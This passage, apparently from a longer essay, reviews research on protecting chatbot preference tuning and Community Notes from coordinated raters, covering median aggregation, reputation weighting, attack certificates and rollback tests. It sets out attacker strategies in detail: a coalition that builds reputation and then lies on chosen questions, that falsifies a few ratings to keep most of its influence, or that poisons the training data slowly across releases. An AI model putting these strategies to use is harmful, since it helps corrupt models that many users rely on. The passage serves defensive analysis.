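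Full protection can also sacrifice most of the benefit of training on feedback. Kleine Buening and colleagues prove that with k raters, any strategyproof method can be limited to 1/k of the best achievable average benefit, or 1% with 100 raters. They treat training as an election and apply a classic theorem about voting. A strategyproof voting rule must either follow one fixed voter or choose between the same two options every time. A rule that follows one voter does badly when everyone else disagrees with that voter, and a rule limited to two options does badly when both are nearly worthless.

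#### A median instead of an average

Kleine Buening and colleagues get around this limit by assuming that training can adjust the model's behaviour on each feature independently. Their method estimates how much each rater values each feature and takes the median across raters for each one. A rater whose value is already above the median gains nothing by exaggerating it, because the median doesn't change, and reporting a value below the median could only move it further from what the rater wants. Because the estimates are uncertain, the method selects the model with the best worst case across all the medians that fit the data.

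With d features and n comparisons from each of k raters, the two bounds are roughly

gain from lying ≤ √(d/n)

shortfall from the best model ≤ √(d/k) + k√(d/n)

These bounds leave out constants, logarithms and factors for how well the comparisons cover the model's possible behaviour. Quadrupling the number of comparisons per rater halves the possible gain from lying. The shortfall is more of a problem. With ten features and 1,000 raters, its first part is 0.1, but reducing the second part to 0.1 would take a billion comparisons from each rater. The method may do far better than its upper bound, but a company with very many users who each rate only a few answers is badly placed to rely on it.

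The guarantee covers one person lying in a dataset that the company collects once, so it doesn't address coalitions or distinguish patient attacks from bursts. A simple median limits a coalition's influence on a question that honest people also rate. If 10% of raters give the highest possible value, the median moves to about the 56th percentile of the honest raters. In the brand example, suppose honest raters' preferred shares follow a bell curve around 20% with a standard deviation of 10 percentage points. The group then moves the chatbot to 21.4%, compared with 28% under an average, however long it keeps rating.

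This protection can harm honest minorities. Karimireddy and colleagues trained a classifier of handwritten digits on data in which one digit made up half of the examples, another a quarter, and so on. Even with no attackers, classifiers trained with median-based rules learned to recognise only the two most common digits. A chatbot trained this way might ignore what a smaller language community or people with a rare illness want from it.

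#### When ordinary tuning is strategyproof

A result from Wojtowicz, Doshi-Velez and colleagues (2026), in *Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment*, seems to contradict this. They prove that standard preference tuning is strategyproof when the training questions have the same mix as the questions people later ask, each person's benefit is a weighted sum of known features, and raters always choose the answer they prefer. Tuning then has the same average effect as picking a random rater for each question and following that person's choice. Under that procedure, a false vote can only help the answer the voter likes less.

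Real raters don't always choose the option they prefer, which gives them an incentive to lie. Under the usual formula for preferences, someone who slightly prefers A to B may choose A 60% of the time and B 40% of the time, a net effect of 0.2 per vote in favour of A. If they choose A every time, the net effect is 1, five times as much, because training treats consistency as a sign of a strong preference.

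Ignoring the strength of preferences removes this incentive, but then a few people with a lot at stake can lose to many who hardly care. Wojtowicz and colleagues prove that, in the worst case, picking a random rater can lose almost all of the achievable benefit. They found only limited losses in four sets of real choices, including 2,387 people's ratings of chatbot answers, because such lopsided conflicts did not arise there.

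A coalition has less need to exaggerate than a lone user does, because it can open more accounts or find a question that nobody else rates. Strategyproofness prevents neither, and even under ideal conditions, a group's influence on a question equals its share of the ratings on that question. A group that sincerely wants its brand in every answer doesn't have to lie. Wojtowicz and colleagues note that standard tuning already distributes influence through the choice of who enters the pool of raters.

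### Weighting raters by their record

A company could instead give more influence to people whose earlier ratings proved accurate. Hao and Duan (2024), in *Online Learning from Strategic Human Feedback in LLM Fine-Tuning*, analyse a system in which raters estimate, for each pair of answers, the probability that the first is better. The company trains and releases the model, observes which answer customers actually preferred, and adjusts every rater's weight:

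new weight = old weight × (1 − a × average squared error)

A rater who thinks the probability is 70% minimizes their expected error by reporting 70%, so raters can expect to keep the most weight by reporting honestly. With a suitable value of a, the company's extra loss over T rounds, compared with always following the best single rater, grows no faster than √T. Under plain averaging, this extra loss can grow in proportion to T.

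For 100 raters and 100 rounds, the recommended value of a is about 0.2. Suppose honest raters have an average squared error of 0.1, while a coalition that starts with 10% of the total weight has an error of 0.5. The coalition's share falls to 1.9% after 20 rounds and 0.15% after 50. This works well against a group that lies from the start and keeps lying, but a short burst of false ratings is over before the weights have changed much.

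Hao and Duan also prove that a median encourages lying in their setting, although Kleine Buening and colleagues use one to discourage it. Kleine Buening and colleagues assume that raters care about how the model behaves, whereas Hao and Duan assume that they care only about their own weight. Under a median only the middle report counts, so raters who care only about their weight try to guess the middle and may all settle on the same arbitrary value.

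Most manipulators presumably want to use the influence they gain, and a coalition can forecast honestly for 50 rounds, keep its 10% share, and then lie about the question it cares about. With the same error rates as before, its weight relative to honest raters would then halve only every eight rounds. Hao and Duan's proof doesn't cover this case. Their method also needs a trustworthy record of what customers preferred. If that record comes from the same public buttons, the coalition can falsify it as well as the forecasts. Their simulations used artificial raters with randomly generated preferences, so they don't establish how people would behave.

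#### Reputation without an answer key

Community Notes has no independent record of which notes are good. *Quality-Sensitive Matrix Factorization for Community Notes* (Goyal, Arora and Goel, 2026) proposes estimating each rater's reliability from the ratings themselves. X's basic model adjusts for a rater's leniency and political position, then gives everyone equal influence on a note's score. Their model adds a number ρ for each rater, which measures how closely the rater's adjusted ratings follow the notes' estimated quality. Raters with a low ρ have less influence.

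Goyal and colleagues found that a simpler rule, trusting the raters whose behaviour is easiest to predict, would give more weight to politically extreme raters. This is because strict partisans are very predictable.

The researchers tested their method on 45 million ratings of about 365,000 notes from the six months before the 2024 US presidential election. On heavily rated notes, it needed 26% to 40% fewer ratings to match the existing model's accuracy. Accuracy here can only mean agreement with the score a note reaches after many ratings, because there is no independent verdict. When they added simulated coordinated attacks to the real data, the targeted notes' scores moved substantially less than under the existing model. The method is one of the few defences that could make a system respond faster to honest users.

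Goyal and colleagues claim protection against "naive attacks" and stop short of a full guarantee. Their formula suggests how a patient group could get around the defence. Leaving out a term that pulls ρ towards 1, it is

ρ = sum of (adjusted rating × note's quality) / sum of (note's quality)²

If an account rates 200 notes in line with their quality, then reverses its judgement on ten equally clear-cut notes, its ρ falls from 1 to 190/210, or about 0.90. The attacker can therefore choose ten notes to rate falsely and keep about 90% of the account's influence. The method works much better against raters who are consistently unreliable, because an account that rated falsely half the time would have a ρ close to zero.

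New accounts are another weakness. They start with ρ = 1 and a neutral political position, and apparently neutral raters have the most influence on the model's estimate of a note's quality. Starting new accounts at ρ = 0 would remove that advantage, but it would exclude honest newcomers until they built up a record.

Adapting this method to a chatbot would take some work, because it depends on many people rating the same notes, and chatbot users mostly see different answers. A company could ask a random sample of users to judge a common set of answers and use the results to estimate how reliable each of those users is, but it would learn little about users outside the sample.

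### Bounds that hold for any strategy

Attackers keep finding strategies that a defence's designers hadn't considered. In *Keeping up with dynamic attackers*, Bose, Lessard and colleagues (2025) therefore calculate an upper limit, which they call a certificate, on the harm any strategy can do. Their attacker sees every state of the model and chooses each false data point accordingly. Each round's data point is false with a fixed probability, which corresponds to the coalition share α.

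The proof assigns a number, here called a potential, to every possible state of the model. Suppose that in every state, the harm in the current round plus the expected rise in potential is at most c. If the potential stays within fixed limits, its rises and falls nearly cancel out over many rounds, so the long-run average harm can't exceed c.

The brand example is simple enough to work through. Let the harm be θ, the share of answers that recommend the brand, and let the potential be θ/η. If the group asks for a share x in some round, the expected rise in potential is

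(1 − α)μ + αx − θ

Adding the harm θ leaves (1 − α)μ + αx. Since x can't exceed 1, this is at most 0.9 × 0.2 + 0.1 × 1 = 0.28. So no timing can raise the long-run average above 28%, the level that constant pressure reaches. The step size has cancelled out, so the limit is the same for fast and slow chatbots. This assumes that the group's share of the feedback on the question stays at 10%.

The settings can matter under other measures of harm and other learning rules. Bose and colleagues choose the settings that minimise the model's ordinary error plus κ times the certificate. A larger κ gives more robustness but also more ordinary error.

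They tried this on reward learning with HelpSteer, a public dataset of answers scored for qualities such as helpfulness and correctness. They used BERT, an older language model, to turn each prompt and answer into a list of numbers, then trained a linear reward model on these lists. They varied the learning rate and the strength of a penalty pulling the model's weights towards zero, which acts much like an anchor. According to both the certificates and the simulated attacks, poorly chosen settings left the reward model vulnerable. The settings chosen by their method gave lower certificates.

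This comes unusually close to testing inertia against an adaptive attacker, because Bose and colleagues varied both a step size and a kind of anchor. But they did not train a chatbot on the resulting rewards, and they left deep learning models to future work. The honest data also came from a fixed distribution, so the calculation does not measure the harm from tracking lag.

Certificates of this kind address long-running attacks. A burst of manipulation in the week before an election adds almost nothing to an average over an unlimited future, so a model with a reassuring certificate could still be badly manipulated that week.

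### Adopt slowly, withdraw quickly

A company can also adopt new behaviour slowly but restore an earlier version quickly. OpenAI restored an earlier version of GPT-4o in about a day. None of the studies above tested this approach against a coordinated group, so the case for it rests on simple calculations.

The asymmetry should not apply to the ratings. Suppose a chatbot uses η = 0.05 when raters want a brand mentioned more often and η = 0.5 when they want it mentioned less often. In each round, honest raters want the brand in either 30% or 10% of answers, with equal probability. They want 20% on average, but the chatbot settles at around 12% because it reacts more strongly to downward fluctuations. Complaints shouldn't trigger a rollback automatically either, or a coalition could block any release it disliked.

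A safer trigger is a fixed test set, a list of questions the company asks every new version. The company must then choose which earlier version to compare the answers with. In the earlier re-anchoring example, a planted answer started at 1% and its odds rose by a factor of 1.65 with each release. Suppose the company samples 1,000 answers to the relevant question from each version and investigates when the planted answer's share has risen by more than three standard errors.

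| Rise in the odds per release | Compared with the last release | Compared with the original version |
|---|---|---|
| 1.65 times | Alarm at the fifth release, when the answer is at 11% | Alarm at the third release, at 4% |
| 1.11 times | No alarm, except by chance | Alarm at the 11th release, at 3% |

In the slower attack, the attackers' answer can eventually displace all others without any release differing noticeably from the one before. Comparing each release with the previous one therefore protects mainly against bursts, while comparing it with a fixed reference also exposes slow attacks. The company still needs to compare each release with the previous one, because this helps identify which version introduced a sudden change and which one to restore.

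Legitimate changes also move the model away from the original, so someone has to decide which differences to accept. If the company replaces the reference after every alarm, it is re-anchoring again. With 1,000 test questions, chance alone would produce one or two alarms per release. A coalition can also look for a subject that the test set doesn't cover.

Slow adoption can mean giving a new version to 1% of users before everyone else. This limits how many people see a bad release before the company withdraws it. That helps against a sudden burst of manipulation but does little against a gradual attack in which every release looks harmless.

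After a rollback, the company still has to remove the misleading ratings from its stored data, which is much easier if it has kept a record for each account. It also loses any improvements learned from honest ratings since the version it restores. If it discovers the slower attack at the 11th release and returns to the original, it loses ten releases' worth of improvements, which is about two days of updates at Cursor's fastest pace and nearly two years at the pace of GPT-4o's major updates.
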